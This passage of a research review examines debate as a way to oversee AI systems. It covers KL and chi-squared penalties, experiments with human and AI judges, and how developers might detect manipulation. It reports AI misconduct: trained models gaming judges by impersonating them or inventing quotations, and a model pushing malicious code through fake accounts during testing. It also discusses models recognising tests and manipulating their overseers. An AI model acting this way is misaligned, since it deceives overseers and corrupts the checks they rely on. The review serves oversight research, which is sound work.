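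If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. In persuasion, the errors probably are related to true quality. A debater with a bad case has more use for tricks than one with a good case, so large overestimates by the judge are likely to go with false answers.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to be light-tailed. They looked at the scores of tens of thousands of sampled texts and searched for texts with unusually high scores. Outputting their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 but raised the average score by less than 0.03. They caution that future sources of reward may be different.

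Nobody has measured the tails of a human judge's errors. A win-or-lose verdict helps because it limits any error to the difference between losing and winning, and Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with a maximum prevents the catastrophic case. But this limit gives little protection when the penalty is weak. Suppose an honest message wins 70% of the time and a manipulative one always wins. By the formula for the best response, the probability of the manipulative message relative to the honest one is multiplied by e^(0.3/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. That factor is about 20 for λ = 0.1 and about ten trillion for λ = 0.01.

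### A stricter penalty

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so outputs that were once extremely rare count for much more. The table compares the limits, each set to its value when the best of 50 drafts is chosen.

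| What the developers limit | Value for the best of 50 | Highest possible rate of a one-in-a-million message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The multiple for any single output | 50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence | about 24 | about 1 in 200 |
| KL divergence | about 2.9 | about 1 in 4 |

Laidlaw and colleagues consider a score reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speeds normally go with shorter journeys. A system that optimized average speed broke this correlation by having self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while other drivers waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a system gets a lower true reward than the ordinary behaviour it started from.

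They prove that the improvement in true reward, measured in standard deviations, is at least

(1/*r*) × (improvement in score − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)),

where *r* is now the correlation, χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and the improvement in score is also in standard deviations. If the expression in brackets is positive, the system has really improved.

This gives a way to calculate how many drafts a judge can choose from with a guaranteed improvement in quality. If the judge's scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the limit is five drafts. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 50. Choosing from more drafts, even many more, may still help, but developers would then be relying on the judge's errors being harmless. The calculation also requires knowing the correlation, which is hard to measure on questions without an answer key.

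The proposal also covers sequences of actions. An ordinary KL penalty compares what two systems do in each situation, while Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often the systems reach each one. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly smaller doses of insulin at each step led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The ordinary penalty produced a true reward of about −73,400, slightly worse than the −72,600 of the starting treatment. The new penalty produced −47,600, close to the −43,400 of a system trained on the true reward.

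This resembles the problem of three separately quantilized messages, in which each step looks normal but together they produce an unusual conversation. The two comparisons are equivalent for a single chatbot reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge as developers train models on longer conversations. With single replies, the chi-squared penalty led to a true score of 16.94, only slightly better than the KL penalty's 16.81. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without any penalty lowered this to 9.16.

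### Limits in current training

Recent evidence on the ordinary KL penalty is mixed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that smaller penalties go with more reward hacking, as expected. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found little effect. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model using another language model's judgments as the reward, then checked the results with a much larger model. The trained models exploited the judge in similar ways at all four penalty strengths tested and with no penalty. This setup is the closer of the two to oversight by argument, although the judge had no opponent's objections to consider and gave its verdicts without reasoning first.

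Developers may also stop using such limits. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large training runs that succeeded without a KL penalty, and calls the penalty a last-resort hedge that doesn't fix a faulty score. Omitting the penalty makes sense when fixed rules can check the answers, as in mathematics, because a model that moves far from its starting point may have learned to reason better. But when a person judges the answers, the model may instead have learned what that person will believe.

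Quantilization and best-of-*n* avoid some of these difficulties, because developers can apply them to finished drafts and know exactly how much selection they have added. One recent experiment varies *q* to control how hard debaters search against an image classifier. For written arguments, the main obstacle is still the base distribution. If a model is weak enough to trust, its arguments may contain little that an expert judge doesn't know, while a more capable model has usually been rewarded in training for pleasing people.

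## Whether an opposing debater keeps judges accurate as systems get stronger

Quantilizers and penalties keep a system in the band by restricting it. An opposing debater might make those restrictions unnecessary. If an equally strong opponent can expose every trick a system learns as it gets stronger, judges could stay accurate however strong the two become, and the band would have no upper limit.

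For that to happen, the truth needs an advantage that lasts as both debaters improve.

### What the theory asks of the judge

Irving and colleagues' PSPACE proof models the judge as a fast algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the algorithm can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If a system proposes answers for it to check, it can also handle puzzles like sudoku, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check.

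An opponent extends the range again. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 mean that the judge accepts answer *x* to question *q* after hearing reply *y*. The first debater can win a two-turn debate if

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that some answer survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "for some" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the best possible play covers all of PSPACE, the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

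In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about how many primes there are in a range of about 10³⁰ numbers, too many for anyone to check directly. Alice, the first debater, gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

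This works only if Bob knows which half contains the mistake and the judge is right about the last number. A judge who is right about 99% of the numbers can still pick the wrong winner, because the debaters choose which number the judge sees. Suppose the judge is right about every number up to 100 except 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. There are 25 primes up to 100, but Alice claims 26 and counts 91 among them. Bob correctly objects at every step, which leads the debate to 91, and the judge wrongly sides with Alice.

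In a real conversation, Bob could point out that 91 is 7 × 13. A reply like this wouldn't help if the judge's mistake couldn't be corrected briefly or if the judge refused to accept the correction. The theorem avoids this difficulty because its judge is chosen to suit each problem, whereas human judges bring their own mistakes. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, and only experiments can show how far it applies to people.

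### Early experiments with weak and strong debaters

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports on 413 debates and consultancies about science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. The debaters had the full story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Some debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, and the others were GPT-4.

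When GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. With human debaters, who were more skilled, accuracy was higher in debates (84%) but lower in consultancies (74%). We would expect this if an opponent removes the band's upper limit, but the trend is tentative because only the difference between the two human conditions was statistically significant.

The judges' mistakes give some reason to expect the trend to continue. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts with human consultants, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would probably hide it better. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. But in 38% of those debates the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29% the dishonest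 debater had exploited a false intuition. Michael and colleagues also warn that their dishonest debaters may not have found the best strategies.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories but had language models do all the arguing. They made the models more persuasive by generating several drafts of each argument, up to 16 in the main tests, and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges chose the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as consultants did. With the strongest debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% in consultancies and 60% with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

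This is direct evidence that selecting debaters for persuasiveness can help judges find the truth when each debater has an opponent. The setting favoured honesty, though, because a dishonest debater couldn't fake a quotation and the judge had no other evidence. Khan and colleagues also limited each debater to 150 words per turn, because their model judges preferred longer arguments.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine kinds of question, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges were consistently more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate also made them more accurate than answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, but otherwise it had little or no advantage. Stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate, and picking the best of four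 drafts of each argument made no clear difference.

The judge's ability also mattered. On questions with no hidden text, the weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters both did better without the debate. A debate seems to help most when the judge can follow the arguments but still has something to learn from them.

In another comparison, Kenton and colleagues looked at cases where the system argued for the answer it would have given anyway. A consultant arguing alone convinced judges about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but also doubted some right ones.

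### People and weaker models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) found a sharp difference between human and AI judges. In the study, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research on them. Judges chose an answer, read a debate of three short turns per side, and chose again.

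| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma showed statistically significant changes. People who talked to a single consultant didn't improve, going from 51% to 49%.

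The human result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The judges started below chance, so guessing again would have raised their score to about 50%. The study divided 507 people among five conditions, and with about 100 in each, a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The evidence is stronger when these judges are pooled with others who read a debate before discussing it in a group. In that larger sample, 61.3% were right.

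The models mostly knew the answers already, so they had less to learn from the debates and were more likely to be misled. Gemma, a much smaller model, may not have been able to evaluate the arguments. These results suggest that experiments using weak models in place of human judges may underestimate how much debate helps people.

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several people. AISI had asked whether giving more weight to confident judges would help. A vote weighted this way was right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. A simple majority vote improved by the same 19 points, so the weighting doesn't seem to have made people learn more from the debates.

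AI judges can also talk each other out of right answers. After a debate, seven copies of the same model discussed their verdicts. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

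The study is mainly evidence about the lower limit of the capability band, because it didn't vary the debaters' skill. It shows that people can learn something from a current model's debates, but it didn't test what a much more persuasive model would do to them.

### Judging across a gap in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave each model one rating as a debater and another as a judge. They used the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of games. The debaters count as winning when the judge picks the wrong answer.

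In debates on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, while on a fourth, capability made little difference to either skill. If more capable models continue to be no better at misleading judges, the capability band has no upper limit. However, these trends come from models that existed in 2025 and were not trained to win debates.

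Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so a method that works 80% of the time at each step has only a 51% chance of working three times in a row. With 400 points of general ability between the first judge and the final system, the best plan would succeed 51.7% of the time using debate, compared with 9% to 14% in three other oversight games. The calculation assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

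The gap between judge and system may not be the best thing to measure. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics using verdicts from fixed AI judges, with no opposing debater. In one pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. That system learned to fool its judge 3.5 times sooner than the system in another pairing, where the judge was better but had a smaller lead over its system.

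Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones accepted fewer wrong ones. Even the best judges made simple mistakes, such as accepting a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of the size of the gap. But if Wang is right that quality matters more, developers might raise the upper limit more by improving the judge than by choosing a weaker system for it to supervise.

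### Training with and without an opponent

Tests of off-the-shelf debaters may miss methods that debaters would learn from training on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on difficult mathematics problems, using a smaller, fixed judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace people's.) In one version, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the other, Bob, the same model in a different role, criticized the solution before the judge decided, and received whatever share of the judge's votes Alice lost.

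Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her answers got worse. She learned to add comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and about 90% of her solutions had them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge roughly kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without an opponent, and then stayed close to its peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline matters because without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

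This is the best evidence so far that an opponent can keep a judge accurate under strong selection pressure. But it worked only when the researchers limited the length of Bob's criticisms. In early trials without a limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long responses. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that without restrictions like this, debaters will probably learn to hack the judge by default. They mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

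An opposing debater can partly protect a weak judge from manipulation, even when it uses manipulative tactics itself. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions and put his claims in capital letters, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the ordinary judge, although she also learned to use capitals and accusations.

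In another, less encouraging test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side it was on. Bob could learn to recognise correct solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

### An image experiment with adjustable pressure

Another experiment from 2026 varied the pressure in small steps, using an improved version of Irving and colleagues' game with digits. The judge is a small image classifier that receives only four of a picture's 36 squares and has to identify which of ten things the picture shows. A consultant who sees the whole picture names an answer and chooses the four squares. In a debate, the first debater names an answer and the two sides take turns choosing squares. The opponent tries to make the judge less confident in that answer.

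The pictures came from three collections (handwritten digits, clothes, and photographs of animals and vehicles). Each collection had an ordinary version and a harder one without the simplest statistical clues.

The consultant can choose four squares in 58,905 ways. At full strength, it shows the set that makes the judge most confident in the named answer. At the weakest setting, it shows a random set. In between, it acts as a quantilizer, picking at random from the top fraction of sets. It always names the answer that would do best on average across the sets it might show. The debaters choose individual squares in a similar way, with each side allowing for the other's possible replies.

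Without an opponent, the named answers became less accurate as the pressure rose. Between the weakest and strongest settings, accuracy fell by 3.1 points on ordinary digits, 22.8 points on the harder digits, and amounts in between on the other four sets. With an opponent, accuracy changed little, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above where it started. At the strongest setting, accuracy was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher with an opponent than without one.

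In consultancies, the judge's own accuracy rose with pressure on five of the six sets, peaked 78% to 95% of the way to full strength, and then fell. On the sixth, ordinary digits, it rose all the way. The band hypothesis predicts this rise and fall, but someone who looked only at the judge's accuracy would conclude that fairly strong pressure was helping, even though the consultant's answers were getting worse almost from the start.

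The two measures differ mainly because they have different starting points. With random squares, the consultant names the answer that the judge would favour on average across all 58,905 views, which is usually a good guide. The judge sees only one of those views, and a single view gives the right answer about 61% of the time on ordinary digits. Better squares help the judge at first, but they also let the consultant name answers that look right in only a few unusual views. The consultant's answers matter more for oversight because people would use them after training.

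Debate prevented this decline, but even at its best setting it beat the random starting point by at most 2.9 points. All the results stayed well below those of a classifier that could see whole pictures. The opponent seems mostly to have kept the first debater from choosing rare sets of squares that fool the judge, and choosing squares at random also avoids those sets.

The researchers then trained new judges on the consultancies and debates, with the correct answers, so the judges could learn how each protocol selects evidence. When these judges could also see the named answer, debate had no clear advantage. On ordinary digits, judges were right 94.4% of the time in consultancies and at most 94.1% in debates. On the harder images of clothes, the figures were 75.5% and 76.1%. Hiding which debater had chosen which square made little difference. The judges had learned to usually believe the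 named answer, but they caught enough lies that honesty was the better strategy.

One debate rule, which let the opponent name an answer early, failed badly because the opponent often named the same answer as the first debater. Neither side then gained anything by showing useful squares, and judges who couldn't see the named answers were right only about 58% of the time. Having the opponent name an answer after all the squares were visible mostly fixed this.

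This does not show that debate only makes up for bad judges. Random squares are informative about a picture, so averaging over them already gives a good answer and leaves debate little to add. But random lines from a novel would rarely answer a question about its plot, and random claims about a medicine might be misleading on average. In such cases there may be no starting point that is both safe and useful.

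The game also doesn't test the complexity argument's premise that debaters do reasoning the judge couldn't do alone, because this judge mainly lacks evidence. When debaters could attach a yes-or-no signal to each square as a very simple form of argument, they mostly used it to repeat the named answer, and accuracy hardly changed.

People are probably more like the fixed judge than the ones that adapted. They can learn from experience, but nobody can retrain them on millions of debates with known answers. This experiment and the mathematics training both suggest that an opponent can prevent much of the damage from strong selection when the judge is fixed.

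### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither debater can find, so an opponent can't show it to the judge. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. She can do this without knowing where the flaw is. Bob may know from a quick test that the number isn't prime. But if the judge doesn't understand the test, Bob has to say which range contains a factor, and finding it could take far more computation than either debater has.

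The judge can't solve this problem by siding with Bob whenever he says there is a mistake somewhere, because Bob could say that about any long argument, including an honest one.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob now estimates the probability that each one is true. He can give every range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, which is consistent with exactly one claim being false. Alice then has to say which of his estimates is wrong and in which direction. If she can't find the flaw, she can't improve on his estimates, so hiding it doesn't help her. If she uses the same trick in the next round, Bob's probability is off by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of smaller claims, which is one in a million for 1,000 claims.

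The solution requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps to be true might not qualify, because slight doubt about each step adds up to serious doubt about the whole. The protocol also needs judges who are right about the smallest claims.

### When judges are wrong about some of the questions

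Extra verdicts don't remove confirmation bias and other systematic errors. For these, Irving has suggested a different protocol, meant for judges who are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones.

The protocol lets Bob mark up to a fraction ε of all possible questions and replace people's answers to them with his own. In the example with primes, he would mark the question about 91 and change the answer to "not prime". If Alice's case depends on people's mistakes, Bob can correct them all and win.

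Bob can also use this power dishonestly. If Alice is right but her case depends on a single answer, he can replace that answer with a false one. With unlimited computation on both sides, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives changes to any fraction ε of the answers. In practice, she needs so many separate lines of support that Bob can't mark them all.

A list of marked questions would be impossibly long, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, Cliff decides whether Bob may change it and is then reset to his saved state, which keeps his decisions consistent. Developers can test Cliff on random questions to make sure he doesn't mark too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

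Debaters also choose which questions reach the judge, which is a more basic problem. Suppose people are wrong about only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally face. Trained debaters might steer every debate to strange questions from that fraction, and people could then be wrong every time. If Bob may mark one in 1,000 ordinary questions, he could mark all the strange ones, and human answers would no longer affect the debate.

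Developers could instead measure ε on the questions they observe in actual debates. They would then have to assume that people are mostly right about those questions, although training may have favoured questions that people get wrong. The questions could also change whenever the debaters find a new strategy.

Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε, since many of the questions people are asked have no known answers. One reply was that teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison, provided developers know which questions to sample. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on a useful task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. The second method gives the most protection possible while still letting the system make progress on the task, but people might still make more mistakes than the chosen ε allows for.

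This protection could also make a debater who is right lose, as an analogy from the same discussion shows. In the analogy, the human judges are replaced with a source that always answers correctly whether a given computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, only a tiny fraction of all possible questions are relevant to it, so Bob can mark all of them and change the answers. Alice then loses unless she can prove her case without the source, even though its original answer would confirm that she is right.

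Something similar could happen in a debate about a rare disease, where the verdict depends on a few facts that few other questions involve. The protocol would work much better for broad questions with many independent lines of evidence, but people often need help with narrow, specialised ones.

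## Whether anyone would notice the upper limit being passed

Irving's protocol for fallible judges requires an estimate of how often people are wrong about questions that have no answer key. Developers who want to keep a system inside the capability band have the same problem. They can see every verdict, how sure each judge was and everything the debaters wrote, but on the questions that matter most they can't check whether the verdicts were right.

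### What a warning would look like

The clearest warning would be judges becoming less accurate and more confident. Suppose judges start out right 75% of the time and 75% confident on average, and after a few months of training they are right 65% of the time and 90% confident. Developers would notice if they had the correct answers. Otherwise they would see only that confidence had risen, which would also happen if the debaters had become better at explaining. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring accuracy, which nobody can do on a question such as which of two safety research plans will work.

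Irving and colleagues hoped that a sudden dependence on speaking order would reveal early hacks. Developers can check for this without an answer key by holding each debate twice, with different judges and the speaking order swapped. If exactly one answer is right and the two verdicts differ, one verdict must be wrong. So if the verdicts differ on 20% of questions, at least 10% of all verdicts are wrong.

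The normal effect of speaking order is harder to establish on difficult questions, because even an honest last speaker can raise a point that would take a long time to answer. To measure it, developers would need debates that they know are free of manipulation, on equally hard questions. Tricks that work whether the debater speaks first or last are also a problem. If the wrong side wins 95% of debates whoever speaks first, the paired verdicts differ less than 10% of the time, and the method shows only that at least about 5% of verdicts are wrong.

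Experimenters need many questions with known answers to test directly whether true answers still have an advantage. Reliably detecting a fall in the honest side's win rate from 70% to 60% takes about 360 debates before the change and 360 after it. They would need that many for each subject, because a system can be close to the limit in one and far from it in another. Exam questions are easy to find, but their answers may have been in the system's training data. The test can't be run on questions that no expert can answer, because there are no known answers to check the results against.

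A test can sometimes detect this problem without an answer key. A consultant argues for answer A to some judges and for answer B to others. Suppose 85% of those who hear the case for A accept it, and 80% of those who hear the case for B accept that. Then at least 80% of the judges who heard the false case believed it, whichever case that was. But if the case for A convinces 90% and the case for B only 20%, A may be true, or it may be a falsehood that is easy to argue for convincingly. The test therefore can't rule the problem out.

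### Why a warning might come late or not at all

Persuasion experiments are slow. They may need thousands of participants, and finding out whether people's new opinions last takes months, whereas a mathematics test can run on a new model overnight. The comparison with expert persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues came out in June 2026, and according to Linch, earlier studies had covered only models from 2024 and 2025. Linch finds it surprisingly hard to know how persuasive AI systems are now, or even how persuasive they were three months ago, and thinks people understand this ability much less well than AI systems' skill at mathematics or cybersecurity.

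Asking the judges is quicker but less reliable, because manipulated judges feel convinced too. In the conspiracy experiments, participants rated the misleading model more highly.

Even judges who could recognise manipulation may not be looking for it. AISI points out that someone checking an AI system's work may find nearly all of it fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. If one argument in 1,000 is manipulative and a judge reads 20 each working day, the judge will see one about every ten weeks.

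The system may also behave differently during a test. During AISI's testing, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure a real developer. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or the models' awareness of being tested. A good result on a manipulation test is hard to interpret if two organisations that have studied the same incident can't agree on this.

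If developers always check answers to quiz questions and never check policy advice, training may teach the model to be careful only with quiz questions, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the related concern that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks.

Finally, a new model may be much more capable than the last one. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of tests on an upcoming model, Astra, OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It is encouraging that OpenAI noticed within days, but it had cybersecurity tests ready to run and a threshold to compare the results with. A similar advance in persuasion might go unnoticed until someone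 next ran a large experiment with people.

### How developers could improve their chances

As one remedy, developers could mix questions with known answers into the judges' real work, without telling the judges or the system which they are. Good candidates are questions whose answers aren't public, such as what an unpublished experiment found. Suppose a system takes part in 1,000 debates a week and 5% of them are tests. Developers would collect 360 test verdicts in about seven weeks. That would be enough to detect the ten-point fall in the earlier example if they already had 360 verdicts from an earlier period to compare. Some tests could include planted manipulation, which would also give judges a reason to stay alert.

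This method works when manipulation is common. A system that misled judges on one question in 200 would probably go undetected, because judges make honest mistakes far more often than that. The method also fails if the system can recognise the test questions. To prevent this, the test questions would have to match the real ones in difficulty as well as style, but the hardest real questions are the ones without known answers.

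Fresh judges could help detect the slow persuasion that Dai worried about. Developers could give the same question to someone who has worked with the system for a year and to an equally qualified person who has never used it. If their verdicts increasingly differ, the system may have persuaded the experienced judge, or that judge may have learned a lot about the subject. Developers would still need some questions with known answers to find out which of the two is usually right. A fresh judge who reads the same transcript can fall for the same trick, so it would be safer to give the newcomer the evidence and a neutral rewording of each side's claims.

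Panels could also expose a system that manipulates only the people who are easy to fool, as the models trained on simulated users did. If 100 judges are normally right 80% of the time and the system makes two of them wrong every time, the average falls only to 78.4%, which could pass for chance. But a judge who gets 20 test questions in a row wrong would stand out. Even without an answer key, developers could notice that the same two people kept disagreeing with everyone else.

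Developers should look at each judge's record as well as the average, and collect verdicts before the judges talk to each other, because discussion can remove the disagreement that would have been the warning. But a trick that works on nearly everyone produces no disagreement, so a unanimous panel would be falsely reassuring.

The most reliable check is a task whose result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a judge could hear arguments about whether a program works and make a decision, and then someone could run the program. Researchers can easily repeat this with every new model and track how often the approved programs fail. If that rate rises while the judges stay confident, the debaters are probably winning by something other than good reasons.

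The result is hard to apply to other subjects. A system may argue honestly about programs because people test them, and less honestly about public policy. Some questions that nobody can check today will become checkable, for example when a laboratory carries out a research proposal. But if that work takes a year and a new model arrives every three months, any warning will reach the developers about four models later.

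### What the companies track

Google has the most explicit threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still includes it. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm.

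Google tests how close models are to its critical levels and sets alert thresholds that should warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind (2026) says its experiments with human participants measure both efficacy and propensity, or roughly how well a model's manipulation works and how readily the model resorts to it. The distinction also makes sense for oversight, because a model that could manipulate judges but never tries is much less of a problem than one that often tries.

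Still, the threshold would be a poor way to detect that a system had passed the band's upper limit. Google doesn't give a figure for a substantial change, and it calls the level exploratory because research on severe manipulation is at an early stage. It also treats manipulation as misuse, in which someone uses a model against other people. For misuse, it requires adequate deployment safeguards before external release but not before internal use or further development. Training against judges is part of development, so a system could learn to manipulate them before this requirement applied.

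Manipulation of Google's own staff might instead come under a separate level for stealth and situational awareness. That level covers models that might seriously undermine human control by getting around basic oversight, and Google does assess internal use for it. The definition doesn't mention persuasion, though a model that can persuade its overseers has a way around them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, adds that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

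In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI graded persuasion from low to critical, as it did cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it would handle persuasion outside the framework. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Version 2 of the framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also has research categories for abilities that OpenAI is still working out how to assess, but persuasion isn't among those either, as Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

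OpenAI now relies on its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These may well reduce political manipulation, but they don't require anyone to measure how persuasive a new model is before releasing it or training it further.

OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Political persuasion arguably fails the last test, because campaigns take time and opponents can answer them. Manipulating a judge during training is harder to dismiss, because every mistaken verdict immediately becomes a reward, and an unnoticed mistake won't be corrected. OpenAI lists "undermining safeguards" as a research category, which could include persuading the people who operate them.

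Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds, none of them for persuasion. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one automated research, and one misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. Manipulation comes up under the last two. Anthropic worries that systems used widely inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained, or the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Once AI systems can automate research, Anthropic wants safety analyses to consider whether the risk of such manipulation makes much of the key evidence suspect.

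This comes closer than Google's definition to the problem of a manipulated judge. But its warning to developers to be suspicious doesn't include a measurement that would show when suspicion is justified. Anthropic admits it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard for misaligned systems, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the August 2026 edition, it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Several limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are also reasons for doubt about persuasion. Models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their capabilities and propensities might change suddenly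 with scale. The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment, and a reader persuaded by that review is in much the same position as a judge listening to a consultant.

### When safety depends on limited capability

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined Anthropic's assessment of misalignment in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

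The capability band rests on the same kind of argument. If training had made the models reliably honest, a more capable model trained the same way might be just as safe. But if they are safe because they can't yet do much harm, each new model weakens the argument, and someone has to notice when it no longer holds. Anthropic's policy allows the case for safety to rely heavily on capability limits at first, but expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the models' propensities as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

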